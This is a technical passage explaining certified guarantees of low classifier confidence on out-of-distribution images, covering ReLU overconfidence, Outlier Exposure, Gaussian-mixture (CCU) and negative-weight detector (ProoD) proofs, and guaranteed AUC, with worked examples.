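# Certified Guarantees of Low Classifier Confidence on Out-of-Distribution Regions

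## Confidence, outliers and what a certificate states

An image classifier is a program, usually a neural network, that assigns a picture to one of a fixed number of classes. It also gives each class a probability, and people commonly use the largest one to judge how far to trust the answer. This is unreliable for pictures that belong to none of the classes. A classifier for cats and dogs has to divide its probability between "cat" and "dog" even when the picture shows a bus, and it often gives nearly all of it to one of them. Since 2019, researchers have built classifiers for which they can prove that no class gets nearly all the probability in certain regions of the input space.

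The network itself computes one real number per class, the logit. The softmax function turns the logits $f_1, \dots, f_K$ of the $K$ classes into probabilities:

$$p_k = \frac{e^{f_k}}{e^{f_1} + e^{f_2} + \dots + e^{f_K}}$$

The classifier's confidence at the input $x$ is the largest of these probabilities. It is lowest when all $K$ classes are equally probable, and this uniform confidence is $1/K$, or 10% with ten classes.

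In-distribution inputs are the kind the classifier learned to label. For CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small colour photographs in ten classes, they are new photographs of dogs, trucks and so on. Outliers, or out-of-distribution inputs, belong to none of the classes. Valdenegro-Toro (2026), in *Uncertainty in Machine Learning*, uses a broader definition that includes dogs of breeds missing from the training photographs, but the certificates discussed below concern pictures with no correct class. Near outliers are much harder to recognise than far ones. For CIFAR-10, pictures from CIFAR-100, a related collection with a hundred other classes, count as near, while handwritten digits and pictures of textures count as far.

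Low confidence can serve as an alarm. When confidence falls below the operator's threshold, the system withholds its answer and hands the case to a person or another system. Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018), in *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data*, give two examples: in medical diagnosis a doctor would check the finding, and a self-driving car might use a second set of sensors. The alarm works only if outliers get low confidence, but Hein and colleagues proved that ReLU networks, the most common type, almost always give high confidence far from the data.

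### Why ReLU networks grow confident far from the data

Their theorem concerns networks whose only nonlinear parts are the ReLU function, which replaces negative numbers with zero, and close relatives such as leaky ReLU and max pooling. Each ReLU unit is either on or off. As long as no unit switches, the network is a chain of affine maps (each a matrix multiplication plus a constant), so it is affine too. There are finitely many on-off patterns, so the network divides the input space into finitely many convex pieces with flat sides and is affine on each.

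Now take an input $x$ and move outwards along the ray $\alpha x$, with $\alpha$ growing. A straight line that leaves a convex piece cannot come back to it. Since there are only finitely many pieces, the ray must at some point enter one that it never leaves. From there on every logit has the form

$$f_k(\alpha x) = \alpha \langle v_k, x \rangle + a_k,$$

where $v_k$ and $a_k$ are fixed. Each logit changes at a constant rate, and the class with the largest rate, say $k^*$, pulls ahead of all the others by a margin that grows linearly. Its probability is

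$$\frac{1}{1 + \sum_{l \neq k^*} e^{-\alpha \langle v_{k^*} - v_l,\, x \rangle + a_l - a_{k^*}}},$$

and every term of the sum shrinks to zero, so confidence tends to 1. The argument needs a single largest rate. Ties occur only for a negligible set of directions, provided that no two classes share the same vector $v_k$ on a piece, and Hein and colleagues find it hard to imagine a normally trained network that violates this condition.

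The same thing happens with two classes and one input variable. If the logits differ by $2x$, the confidence for positive $x$ is $1/(1+e^{-2x})$, which is 88.1% at $x = 1$, 99.75% at $x = 3$ and about 99.9999998% at $x = 10$. If all the training data lay between −1 and 1, the classifier would be more confident about any input outside that range than about the examples it was trained on. High confidence scores also barely reflect distance from the decision boundary. *Softmax is not Enough (for Adaptive Conformal Classification)* (2026) describes this as saturation: once confidence is above about 99%, an input ten times as far from the boundary gets almost the same score.

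Rescaling the output does not help. Temperature scaling, a common correction for overconfidence, divides all logits by a constant $T$. With $T = 10$, the example's confidence at $x = 100$ equals its earlier confidence at $x = 10$, and it still approaches 1 as $x$ grows. Letting the classifier reject uncertain inputs also fails, because it assigns these inputs high confidence. Hein and colleagues concluded that only a change in the architecture could remove the problem.

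Hein and colleagues point out that their theorem about infinity does not directly apply to images, because pixel values lie between 0 and 1 and an image cannot be moved outwards for ever. They still tested the construction by multiplying random noise images by a growing factor until an ordinary network reached 99.9% confidence. The median factor was 1.5 for a classifier of handwritten digits (the MNIST collection) and 8.1 for CIFAR-10. The results are no longer valid images, so they projected the pixel values back into the permitted range, and over 98% of the images still had confidence above 95% on all four datasets they tried. Other inputs, such as time, have no natural limit. *Bayesian meta-learning for modeling Alzheimer's disease progression* (2026) cites the theorem for networks that predict a disease score from a brain scan and a time.

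The theorem does not cover smooth activation functions such as GELU, and Rocha, Dutra and colleagues (2026) warn in *Exactness at Inference* that it does not automatically extend to them. A single GELU unit flattens out on one side, but the raw output of the GELU network they measured diverged on both sides. Because they measured only the raw output of one network, it remains open whether a general result about confidence holds.

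### Outlier Exposure and the points between the samples

The obvious remedy is to train the network to have low confidence on outliers. *Deep Anomaly Detection with Outlier Exposure* (Hendrycks, Mazeika and Dietterich, 2018) introduced Outlier Exposure (OE), which trains the network on both its labelled images and a large, varied set of outlier images. The network learns to predict the correct class on the labelled images, while an additional loss term pushes all class probabilities towards $1/K$ on the training outliers. The test outliers are kept separate from these, so the test measures whether low confidence carries over to new kinds of picture.

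Training on outliers largely carried over to kinds the classifier had not seen. For CIFAR-10, the average AUC, a measure of separation explained below for which 100% is perfect, rose from 89.3% to 97.8%. A classifier of house numbers whose training outliers were all natural photographs could pick out emojis. Valdenegro-Toro is more sceptical of training a detector on outlier data, arguing that there are almost infinitely many possible outliers and any dataset contains only a few kinds. The results of Hendrycks and colleagues are evidence against such a general objection, at least when the training outliers come from a collection as broad as 80 million images from the web.

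This evidence is still incomplete, because OE lowers confidence at individual images and the usual test measures it at other individual images. Without a limit on how quickly the network's output can change, its values at any finite number of points imply nothing about the points in between.

Bitterwolf, Meinke and Hein (2020), in *Certifiably Adversarially Robust Detection of Out-of-Distribution Data*, illustrate this with a CIFAR-100 photograph of a chimpanzee, which they gave to several CIFAR-10 classifiers. An ordinary network was overconfident on it, while the OE network correctly had low confidence. They then searched for the change of at most 0.01 per pixel, on a scale from 0 to 1, that would most raise the OE network's confidence. A change this small, about two and a half of the 255 brightness steps in an ordinary image file, is hardly visible, but it made the OE network overconfident.

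Hein and colleagues trained a CIFAR-10 classifier for uniform confidence on smoothed noise. Its average confidence on fresh noise was 10.0%, the lowest possible value. When they searched for higher confidence around each noise image, changing each pixel by up to 0.3, the average rose to 98.5%.

### The parts of a certificate

A certificate is a proof that a particular trained model's confidence is at most a stated bound for every input in a stated region. The region is often a ball of radius $\epsilon$, meaning all inputs within distance $\epsilon$ of some centre. In the $l_\infty$ version, each pixel value may change by at most $\epsilon$, independently of the rest, so the "ball" is a cube. A CIFAR-10 image consists of 3,072 numbers, so its cube has $2^{3072}$ corners, a number with 925 digits, and nobody can check the region by testing every point.

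Bitterwolf and colleagues have a certificate for the chimpanzee photograph. It guarantees that their CIFAR-10 classifier, GOOD₈₀, assigns no class more than 22.7% confidence on any image within the $l_\infty$ ball of radius 0.01 around the photograph, restricted to pixel values between 0 and 1. They trained GOOD₈₀ with interval bounds, which are upper and lower limits that they pass through the network layer by layer. A larger radius would need a new calculation, and so would the same network after further training.

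A measured average supports a much weaker conclusion than a certificate does. Valdenegro-Toro trained a network on MNIST digits and tested it on Fashion-MNIST, a collection of clothing pictures. The AUC was high, at 0.97, but some of the clothing pictures still received very low uncertainty. A good average doesn't rule out failures on individual test images, let alone on untested inputs near them.

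An attack on an outlier detector searches for the point of highest confidence in the ball, usually by following the gradient uphill. The highest confidence it finds is a lower bound on the true maximum, whereas a certificate gives an upper bound, so a failed attack does not prove that confidence is low throughout the ball. In the chimpanzee experiment, a network trained with another method, ACET, also kept low confidence under attack. That is the only evidence for ACET, and a better search might succeed. This is a particular concern because the confidence of networks that are unsure on outliers is often completely flat there, so the gradient is zero and the search has no direction to follow. Some networks looked far more robust than they were until Bitterwolf and colleagues started the search from points that had worked against other networks.

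A certificate can be true but too loose to be useful. An upper bound of 100% on confidence holds for every classifier, and a crude proof method may give a bound of 90% when the true maximum is 15%.

### AUC, adversarial AUC and guaranteed AUC

Researchers use the AUC (area under the ROC curve) to summarise results over many outliers in one number. It equals the probability that a random in-distribution input gets higher confidence than a random outlier, so a perfect detector scores 1, or 100%. Pairs with equal confidence usually count as half, so a classifier with constant output scores 50%. Bitterwolf and colleagues therefore also define a conservative version in which ties count as zero, though the two versions agree for the models in their paper.

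Suppose there are three in-distribution images with confidence 95%, 80% and 60%, and three outliers A, B and C as follows.

| | Measured confidence | Highest confidence an attack found in the ball | Certified upper bound for the ball |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outlier A | 30% | 40% | 55% |
| Outlier B | 50% | 75% | 85% |
| Outlier C | 70% | 90% | 97% |
| Pairs in the right order | 8 of 9 | 6 of 9 | 4 of 9 |

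Three in-distribution images and three outliers make nine pairs. With the measured confidences, only the 60% image and outlier C are in the wrong order, so the AUC is 8/9, or 0.89. The adversarial AUC uses the outliers' confidences after the attack and is 6/9, or 0.67. The guaranteed AUC uses each outlier's certified upper bound and is 4/9, or 0.44. The in-distribution images keep their original confidence in all three calculations.

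The quantity of interest is the worst-case AUC, computed with the true maximum in each ball. Meinke, Bitterwolf and Hein (2021), in *Provably Adversarially Robust Detection of Out-of-Distribution Data (Almost) for Free*, note that its exact value is computationally out of reach but must lie between the guaranteed and the adversarial AUC, which are 0.44 and 0.67 in the example. If the gap is narrow, neither a stronger attack nor a tighter proof could change the result much. For a network without any certificate, the only available guarantee is the trivial bound, an AUC of 0. The OE network of Bitterwolf and colleagues, with CIFAR-100 images as outliers, had an AUC of 92.4%, an adversarial AUC of 11.0% and a guaranteed AUC of 0. The adversarial AUC is the evidence that this network fails, since the guaranteed AUC is 0 only because there is no proof.

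All three numbers depend only on the order of the confidences, so they can be good even when confidence on outliers is high. An ACET classifier for MNIST digits separated handwritten letters from digits with an AUC of 95.9%, but its average confidence on the letters was 75.0%. Someone who reads those confidences as probabilities would be badly misled, even though a well-chosen threshold would detect most of the letters.

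### Far regions, balls and stable labels

Researchers have certified two kinds of region. The first is everything beyond some distance from the training data. Meinke and Hein (2019) gave the first such proof for a neural network in *Towards Neural Networks That Provably Know When They Don't Know*, using Gaussian-mixture densities. Meinke and colleagues later obtained a similar limit from negative weights in a separate detector. A proof that confidence tends to $1/K$ as the input moves ever farther from the data is an asymptotic guarantee. It rules out the high confidence far from the data that the ReLU theorem describes. But it may be of little use for a photograph of a chimpanzee, which is not far from photographs of dogs.

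The other kind of region is a ball around a single point. It can lie close to the training data, where the difficult outliers are, but it is small, and each new outlier needs a separate calculation. Neither guarantee implies the other. A classifier may have uniform confidence at infinity and still be open to attack within 0.01 of the chimpanzee image, and a certificate for that ball does not limit confidence far away.

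Both differ from adversarial robustness in the usual sense, which concerns in-distribution images and requires that the label stay the same under small changes. A low-confidence certificate allows the most probable class to switch from dog to frog and back within the chimpanzee's ball, as long as no class exceeds 22.7%. A network that classified every picture in the ball as a dog with 99% confidence would be stable, but that confidence would be wrong for an outlier. Meinke and colleagues deliberately leave altered in-distribution images aside, because robustness there is known to reduce accuracy and some small changes arguably make an ordinary photograph untypical enough to count as an outlier.

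## Proofs that confidence falls to uniform far from the data

Some classifiers already had the property that ReLU networks lack. In a radial basis function (RBF) network, every logit is a weighted sum of bumps centred on the training images $x_l$:

$$f_k(x) = \sum_l a_{kl}\, e^{-\gamma \|x - x_l\|^2}$$

Far from all training images, every bump is close to zero, so all logits are close to zero and softmax gives nearly uniform confidence. Hein and colleagues proved this and gave an explicit distance beyond which it holds. They called a similar result for a class of neural networks a very important open problem, and considered two ways to get one: adding a model of the data distribution or changing the training. They thought the first was less promising because such models had assigned high density to some outliers. Meinke and Hein nevertheless used the first approach the following year, with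 a density simple enough to control.

### Combining a classifier with a detector

The proofs of Meinke and Hein and of Meinke and colleagues start from the same formula:

$$p(y \mid x) = p(y \mid x, \text{in})\, p(\text{in} \mid x) + \frac{1}{K}\bigl(1 - p(\text{in} \mid x)\bigr)$$

Here $p(y \mid x, \text{in})$ is an ordinary softmax classifier, which may be a ReLU network, and $p(\text{in} \mid x)$ is the estimated probability that the input $x$ is in-distribution. No class is correct for an outlier, so the formula assigns each class a probability of $1/K$ in that case.

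Suppose a CIFAR-10 classifier gives "dog" 99% and "cat" 1%, but $p(\text{in} \mid x)$ is only 5%. The formula then gives about 14.5% to "dog", 9.6% to "cat" and 9.5% to each of the other eight classes. The order of the classes stays the same as long as $p(\text{in} \mid x)$ is positive, because the formula multiplies all the classifier's probabilities by the same number and adds the same constant to each. For a fixed classifier, this step therefore lowers confidence without changing its accuracy.

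No probability exceeds 1, so replacing $p(y \mid x, \text{in})$ by 1 gives an upper bound for every class:

$$p(y \mid x) \le \frac{1}{K} + \frac{K-1}{K}\, p(\text{in} \mid x)$$

The bound no longer depends on the classifier. The theorem about ReLU networks still applies to $p(y \mid x, \text{in})$, whose confidence may approach 1 far from the data, but the combined model's confidence goes to $1/K$ if $p(\text{in} \mid x)$ goes to zero there. The two proofs differ in how they make $p(\text{in} \mid x)$ go to zero.

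### Two Gaussian mixtures

Meinke and Hein named their model CCU, for Certified Certain Uncertainty. It has one probability density for in-distribution images and another for outliers, and Bayes' rule combines them:

$$p(\text{in} \mid x) = \frac{p(x \mid \text{in})}{p(x \mid \text{in}) + \lambda\, p(x \mid \text{out})}$$

The number $\lambda$ is the prior probability that an input is an outlier divided by the prior probability that it is in-distribution. In principle it should reflect how harmful an overconfident answer would be, but Meinke and Hein set it to 1 in their experiments.

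Both densities are Gaussian mixtures, which are sums of bell-shaped components:

$$p(x \mid \text{in}) = \sum_i \alpha_i \exp\left(-\frac{d(x, \mu_i)^2}{2\sigma_i^2}\right), \qquad p(x \mid \text{out}) = \sum_j \beta_j \exp\left(-\frac{d(x, \nu_j)^2}{2\theta_j^2}\right)$$

Each component has a centre ($\mu_i$ or $\nu_j$), a width ($\sigma_i$ or $\theta_j$) and a positive weight that makes the density integrate to 1. CCU uses 100 components for each density. More powerful density models exist, such as variational autoencoders and normalising flows, but Meinke and Hein saw no direct way to control their values far from the data.

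Meinke and Hein use the distance $d(x, y) = \|C^{-1/2}(x - y)\|$, where $C$ is a slightly modified covariance matrix of the training images, because ordinary Euclidean distance compares images poorly. The distance $d$ measures each difference relative to how much the training images vary in that direction. If they vary a lot in overall brightness but little in fine grain, a small amount of added grain counts as a larger step than a moderate change of brightness. Some directions have almost no variation, and dividing by it would make distances extremely large, so Meinke and Hein keep every variance at or above a millionth of the largest. A step in the least variable direction can therefore count up to a thousand times as much as an equal step in the most variable one.

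Training fits the classifier and both mixtures together by maximum likelihood, which means choosing the parameters that make the observed images and labels most probable. The quantity to maximise is the average of

$$\log p(y, x) = \log p(y \mid x) + \log p(x)$$

over labelled images and training outliers. An outlier has no label, so the first term averages over all $K$ classes. If the density term were left out and $p(y \mid x)$ were the plain softmax classifier, this would be the same as Outlier Exposure. In CCU the densities also change the confidence, so errors in confidence influence the fit of the densities as well.

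The proof also requires every outlier component to be wider than every in-distribution component. If each mixture had a single component and the in-distribution one were wider, the in-distribution density would fall more slowly, so $p(\text{in} \mid x)$ would tend to 1 far from the data and the ReLU network's overconfidence would return in full. If the two components had equal widths but different centres, then with one input variable $p(\text{in} \mid x)$ would tend to 0 on one side and to 1 on the other. The condition holds when training starts but could fail later, so after every gradient step Meinke and Hein raise any outlier width that is less than twice the largest in-distribution width.

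### An explicit distance for CCU

Theorem 3.1 of Meinke and Hein states how far away is far enough. For an input $x$, let $x'$ be the nearest training image. Let $i$ be the in-distribution component with the smallest $d(x, \mu_i)/\sigma_i$, and let $j$ be any one outlier component. Write $A$ for the sum of all weights $\alpha$, and $\Delta = \theta_j^2/\sigma_i^2 - 1$, which is positive because of the condition on the widths. Then for any sufficiently small $\epsilon > 0$, every class has probability at most $(1+\epsilon)/K$ if

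$$d(x, x') \ge d(x', \mu_i) + d(\mu_i, \nu_j)\left[\frac{2}{\Delta} + \frac{1}{\sqrt{\Delta}}\right] + \theta_j \sqrt{\frac{2}{\Delta} \log\left(\frac{K-1}{\epsilon\lambda} \cdot \frac{A}{\beta_j}\right)}.$$

The first term accounts for the gap between the nearest training image and the centre of component $i$, and the second for the gap between the two centres. The third is the distance over which the difference in widths makes the in-distribution density negligible. The right-hand side depends on $x$ only through the choice of components and training image. There are finitely many such choices, so the largest value of the right-hand side is a single distance that works for all inputs.

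The proof begins with the density ratio $\rho = p(x \mid \text{in})/p(x \mid \text{out})$. Bayes' rule gives $p(\text{in} \mid x) = \rho/(\rho + \lambda)$, which is at most $\rho/\lambda$. Putting this into the bound on confidence gives

$$p(y \mid x) \le \frac{1}{K}\left(1 + \frac{K-1}{\lambda}\,\rho\right),$$

so it is enough to show that $(K-1)\rho/\lambda \le \epsilon$.

Next, a single exponential replaces each mixture. In the numerator of $\rho$, component $i$ has the largest exponential, so the whole sum is at most $A$ times that exponential. In the denominator all terms are positive, so the sum is at least its $j$-th term. Hence

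$$\rho \le \frac{A}{\beta_j} \exp\left(-\frac{d(x, \mu_i)^2}{2\sigma_i^2} + \frac{d(x, \nu_j)^2}{2\theta_j^2}\right).$$

Two distances now compete in the exponent. Let $r = d(x, \mu_i)$ and $D = d(\mu_i, \nu_j)$. The triangle inequality says that $d(x, \nu_j) \le r + D$, so the exponent is at most $-ar^2 + br + c$ with

$$a = \frac{\Delta}{2\theta_j^2}, \qquad b = \frac{D}{\theta_j^2}, \qquad c = \frac{D^2}{2\theta_j^2}.$$

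Since $a$ is positive, the squared term wins once $r$ is large enough. The requirement on $\rho$ becomes the quadratic inequality $ar^2 - br - c \ge L$, where $L$ is the logarithm in the theorem. It holds whenever

$$r \ge \frac{b}{2a} + \sqrt{\frac{b^2}{4a^2} + \frac{c + L}{a}}.$$

The square root of a sum is at most the sum of the square roots, so $r \ge b/a + \sqrt{c/a} + \sqrt{L/a}$ is also sufficient. Substituting $a$, $b$ and $c$ gives the last two terms of the theorem. Applying the triangle inequality again gives $r \ge d(x, x') - d(x', \mu_i)$, which replaces the distance from the centre with the distance from the nearest training image and adds the first term. As $x$ moves away, the condition holds for ever smaller $\epsilon$, so confidence tends to $1/K$.

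The paper's main text omits $\lambda$ from the logarithm in this formula. The appendix includes it, but both versions lack the factor 2 under the root, which the quadratic requires. Neither omission affects the limit, but the missing factor makes the stated distance too short.

### From one dimension to 3,072

The simplest case has one input variable and one component in each mixture, both centred at 0, with width 1 for the in-distribution and width 2 for outliers. With equal priors, $\lambda$ is 1. The outlier density is half as high at the centre but falls more slowly, so the ratio is

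$$\rho = \frac{e^{-x^2/2}}{\tfrac{1}{2}\, e^{-x^2/8}} = 2\, e^{-3x^2/8}.$$

For ten classes this gives the following bounds.

| Input $x$ | Density ratio | $p(\text{in} \mid x)$ | Upper bound on confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 0.667 | 0.70 |
| 2 | 0.446 | 0.309 | 0.378 |
| 3 | 0.068 | 0.064 | 0.158 |
| 4 | 0.005 | 0.005 | 0.104 |

If there is a training point at 0 and $\epsilon$ is 0.1, the theorem should give a distance at which confidence is at most 0.11. The formula with the factor 2 gives 3.72, where the bound is 0.11. The printed formula gives 2.63, where the bound is still 0.217.

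*Calibrated and uncertain?* (2025) compared classifiers on two-dimensional data with two classes. ReLU networks assigned extreme probabilities to outliers, while nonparametric Bayesian models gave probabilities around 0.5. The paper calls density estimation an obvious choice for warning about outliers, but notes that its data do not represent the complexity of real data.

In the 3,072 dimensions of a CIFAR-10 image the result changes a great deal. Keep both centres at 0 and the widths at 1 and 2. The wider Gaussian now spreads the same total probability over a volume $2^{3072}$ times as large, so its density at the centre is smaller by that factor. At distance $r$ from the centre the ratio is

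$$\rho = 2^{3072}\, e^{-3r^2/8}.$$

It drops to 1 only at $r \approx 75.4$. Between $r = 75.25$ and $r = 75.45$, the bound on confidence falls from 0.997 to 0.104.

Typical samples from the inner Gaussian do not lie near its centre. Each of the 3,072 coordinates contributes about 1 to the squared distance, so nearly all samples are at a distance close to $\sqrt{3072} \approx 55.4$. Between them and the region of low confidence is a gap of about 20 widths, in which the bound is practically 1 and excludes nothing. (The printed formula would place the start of the low-confidence region at about 53.3, closer to the centre than most in-distribution samples.)

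A photograph of a chimpanzee has much the same mixture of smooth areas, edges and fine detail as one of a dog. If its distance from the centre is also similar, that distance is well below 75.4, and the Gaussian mixtures provide no guarantee for it. The classifier's confidence on it may still be low, because training also lowers the confidence of $p(y \mid x, \text{in})$ on outliers. In experiments, CCU separated CIFAR-100 photographs from CIFAR-10 ones with an AUC of 94.2%, but there is no proof of this performance.

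The real CCU model has 100 centres and learned widths, so its threshold is not 75.4. Later work still supports the example's conclusion. Meinke and colleagues write that Gaussian mixtures are not powerful enough for complex image classification and that CCU gives no guarantee for outliers close to the data. Bitterwolf and colleagues calculated CCU's guaranteed AUC for $l_\infty$ balls around several kinds of outlier and got 0 every time.

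### A detector with negative weights

Meinke and colleagues kept the mixture formula in their model ProoD but replaced the densities with a second, smaller ReLU network. This detector calculates a score $g(x)$, and

$$p(\text{in} \mid x) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-g(x)}}.$$

They train the network separately so that they can also bound its output over small balls. The guarantee far from the data requires only two features of the architecture. The last hidden layer uses ReLU units, whose outputs are never negative, and the output layer has only negative weights. Each of these weights is stored as a number $s$ and used as $-e^s$, which keeps it negative during training.

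A detector with one input and one hidden unit shows why this works. Let

$$g(x) = 3 - 2\max(0, x).$$

For positive $x$, the hidden unit's output grows with $x$ and the negative weight lowers the score. With ten classes, the bound on confidence is 0.957 at $x = 0$, 0.342 at $x = 2$ and 0.106 at $x = 4$, and it tends to 0.1 as $x$ grows. With a weight of $+2$, the score would rise instead and $p(\text{in} \mid x)$ would tend to 1.

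For a full-sized network, consider a ray $\beta x$ with growing $\beta$. As in the proof of overconfidence, the ray eventually stays in one piece of the input space where the network is affine. There the last hidden layer has the output

$$h(\beta x) = \beta\, Ux + c,$$

where the matrix $U$ and the vector $c$ are fixed. ReLU outputs can't be negative, so no component of $Ux$ can be negative, or the corresponding output would drop below zero for large $\beta$. If $Ux$ is not zero, at least one component is positive. All output weights are negative, so the score falls at a constant rate to minus infinity. Then $p(\text{in} \mid \beta x)$ tends to 0 and the confidence of ProoD tends to $1/K$. A leaky ReLU in the last hidden layer would break the argument, since its outputs can become ever more negative, and a negative weight would turn them into a rising score.

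The condition $Ux \ne 0$ means that the hidden features keep growing along the ray. Exceptions are not necessarily rare. In the one-unit example, the condition fails for every negative $x$, which is half of all directions. The unit is off there, so the score stays at 3 and the bound on confidence stays at 0.957 however far the input moves. Adding a second unit, $\max(0, -x)$, also with a negative weight, would fix this. The exceptions can also be the worst possible case, because when all units of the last hidden layer are off, the score equals the constant term of the output layer, which is the highest possible score when the weights are negative.

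GOOD, the classifier of Bitterwolf and colleagues from the chimpanzee example, is one such network. Meinke and colleagues found that every unit in its last hidden layer was off in all the outer regions they examined. Its output there happened to be close to uniform, so GOOD kept low confidence along all the rays they tried. In the ProoD detector, the same pattern would leave $p(\text{in} \mid x)$ at its maximum.

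Meinke and colleagues tested experimentally whether a ProoD detector trained on CIFAR-10 has such directions. They started from a random point on a sphere of radius 100 around the origin and moved it along the sphere for 20,000 steps, always towards a higher score. They then increased the radius to 1,000 and took 20,000 more steps. They repeated this search to obtain 100 directions and measured $p(\text{in} \mid x)$ along each. Even the highest of the 100 values fell towards zero as the distance from the origin grew.

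This is good evidence that there are no large exceptional regions. If 3% of the starting directions had been exceptional, the chance of all 100 random starts missing them would have been only about 5%. The search could still have missed a much smaller region, and it does not prove that the condition holds for other trained detectors.

### A distance or only a limit

CCU's theorem gives a single finite distance beyond which confidence is low in every direction. ProoD's theorem describes one ray at a time and gives no distance at which confidence has become low. If the one-unit example is given a second input variable that the detector does not use, the bound reaches 0.106 when the first variable equals 4. The theorem holds on a ray at 60 degrees to the first axis, where the bound reaches that value at distance 8, and also on a ray at 89.9 degrees, where it does so at distance 2,292.

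In exchange, ProoD needs no model of the density of images. Rashid, Hacker and colleagues (2023), in *Preventing Arbitrarily High Confidence on Far-Away Data in Point-Estimated Discriminative Neural Networks*, object to CCU because it does need one, arguing that modelling the data is harder than classifying them. Their model, PreLoad, adds an extra class for outliers. The logits of the ordinary classes are linear in the last hidden features, whereas the extra logit is a sum of the squares of those features with positive weights. If the features grow along a ray, the extra logit eventually exceeds the others and the extra class takes nearly all the probability. Again, the guarantee gives no distance at which this happens. For example, with an ordinary logit of $2x$ and an extra logit of $0.1x^2$, the extra class leads only beyond $x = 20$.

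Weaker results exist for Bayesian networks, which average their predictions over many plausible values of the weights. *Being Bayesian, Even Just a Bit, Fixes Overconfidence in ReLU Networks* (2020) proves for two classes that a Gaussian distribution over only the last layer's weights is enough to control confidence far from the data. But *An Infinite-Feature Extension for Bayesian ReLU Nets That Fixes Their Asymptotic Overconfidence* (2020) explains that the limit is a constant below 1, not necessarily one half. The average logit and the uncertainty about it both grow linearly along a ray, so confidence levels off at an intermediate value.

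Layer normalisation, a common step that rescales the features inside a network, has a similar effect. Rashid and colleagues point out that it keeps the logits bounded, so confidence cannot get arbitrarily close to 1. Such a bound can still be very weak. If one of ten logits exceeds the other nine by 10, confidence is 99.96%.

### Images cannot move off to infinity

Hein and colleagues' objection to their own theorem, that pixel values lie between 0 and 1, applies to all these limits. On this scale, the CIFAR-10 image farthest from the origin is pure white, at a distance of 55.4. ProoD's theorem describes what happens as the distance grows without bound, so by itself it proves nothing about any valid image. The search for exceptional directions was also entirely outside the permitted range, at radii of 100 and 1,000. A program could reject such inputs by checking their pixel values, so the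 theorem is more useful for unbounded inputs such as time.

Overconfidence far from the data may be a symptom of a fault that also affects valid images. Most of the scaled noise images of Hein and colleagues stayed overconfident after projection back into the permitted range, which gives this some support. But training can reduce the problem within that range without removing it at infinity. In the same test on networks trained with ACET, which lowers the highest confidence an attack can find around noise images, only 3.4% of the images stayed overconfident for CIFAR-10 and none for MNIST, but 50.2% did for SVHN, a collection of house numbers. All these networks still reached 99.9% confidence when the scaling factor was large enough.

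Rashid and colleagues tested both situations with the same methods. Their far-away inputs were noise images multiplied by 10,000, which they acknowledge are unrealistic. The other test used six sets of outliers within the pixel range, four of pictures and two of noise. The table shows the percentage of outliers that each CIFAR-10 model accepted when its threshold was set to accept 95% of in-distribution images. DDU fits a Gaussian mixture to the last hidden features of an ordinary network.

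| Model | Far-away noise accepted | Outliers within the pixel range accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary network | 100% | 51.1% |
| Outlier Exposure | 100% | 11.7% |
| DDU | 0% | 38.0% |
| PreLoad | 0% | 6.0% |

Far from the data, DDU was perfect and Outlier Exposure failed completely. Within the pixel range, however, Outlier Exposure let through less than a third as many outliers as DDU. PreLoad did well in both tests, but it also trains its extra class on outlier images. Outlier Exposure trains on outliers too, in a different way, while DDU does not. For ordinary pictures, training on outliers seems to matter more than behaviour at infinity.

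The objection has less force against CCU, because its bound applies at finite distances, which can fall within the pixel range. This depends on the covariance-based distance, which gives most weight to differences in directions where the training images vary little. Uniform noise differs from photographs mainly in those directions, because its pixels vary independently of their neighbours, which rarely happens in photographs. Meinke and Hein drew 200 uniform noise images, with pixel values between 0 and 1, for each of five image collections. For every noise image, the mixtures gave an upper bound on confidence below 1.1 times the uniform value, which is 11% with ten classes.

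## Certified balls around noise images from Gaussian mixtures

The 11% bound for each noise image depends only on the two mixture densities at that image. Meinke and Hein extended the bound to every input within a chosen distance of the image, giving the first certificates of low confidence for a whole neighbourhood of an outlier.

### Bounding the two densities over a ball

In terms of the density ratio $\rho = p(x \mid \text{in})/p(x \mid \text{out})$, the upper bound on CCU's confidence at a single input is

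$$\frac{1}{K} \cdot \frac{1 + K\rho/\lambda}{1 + \rho/\lambda}.$$

This expression increases with $\rho$, so an upper bound on $\rho$ over a ball gives an upper bound on confidence there.

Consider the ball of all inputs $x$ with $d(x, x_0) \le R$. By the triangle inequality, $x$ is at least $d(x_0, \mu_i) - R$ away from the in-distribution centre $\mu_i$ and at most $d(x_0, \nu_j) + R$ away from the outlier centre $\nu_j$. Every Gaussian component decreases with distance from its centre. The smallest possible distances therefore give an upper bound on the in-distribution density, and the largest possible distances give a lower bound on the outlier density. The quotient of these bounds is

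$$b(R) = \frac{\sum_i \alpha_i \exp\left(-\dfrac{\max\{d(x_0, \mu_i) - R,\, 0\}^2}{2\sigma_i^2}\right)}{\sum_j \beta_j \exp\left(-\dfrac{(d(x_0, \nu_j) + R)^2}{2\theta_j^2}\right)}.$$

The maximum with 0 covers the case in which the ball contains the centre $\mu_i$. Corollary 3.1 of Meinke and Hein inserts $b(R)$ in place of $\rho$:

$$\max_{d(x, x_0) \le R} p(y \mid x) \le \frac{1}{K} \cdot \frac{1 + K\,b(R)/\lambda}{1 + b(R)/\lambda}.$$

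The corollary holds for any centre and radius, and unlike the theorem about distant inputs, it doesn't require the outlier components to be wider. Because of the distance $d$, the "ball" is an ellipsoid in pixel space, longer in directions where the training images vary more.

The table shows how tight the bound is for balls centred at 6 in the earlier one-dimensional example, where both mixtures are centred at 0 and their widths are 1 and 2. The true maximum assumes that the softmax classifier gives one class a probability of 1.

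| Radius | Inputs in the ball | $b(R)$ | Certified bound | True maximum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 to 7 | 0.0034 | 0.103 | 0.1002 |
| 2 | 4 to 8 | 2 | 0.70 | 0.104 |
| 3 | 3 to 9 | 554 | 0.998 | 0.158 |

Confidence is almost uniform in the ball of radius 2, but the certificate is nearly useless there because the corollary bounds the two densities at different points. It uses the in-distribution density at 4, where it is highest, and the outlier density at 8, where it is lowest. The outlier density is about 400 times as high at 4 as at 8, so $b$ is about 400 times the largest ratio that occurs in the ball. The bound equals the one for $x = 0$, the centre of the in-distribution. This is because 4 is four widths from the inner component's centre and 8 is four widths from the outer one's, so the exponentials cancel and only the ratio of the weights remains.

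With one component in each mixture, the bound on the ratio is exact if the ball is centred on the line between the two components' centres, because moving along that line towards one centre means moving away from the other. CCU has 100 centres in each mixture, and Meinke and Hein think arrangements that make the bound tight are unlikely for any practical dataset.

### Finding the largest radius

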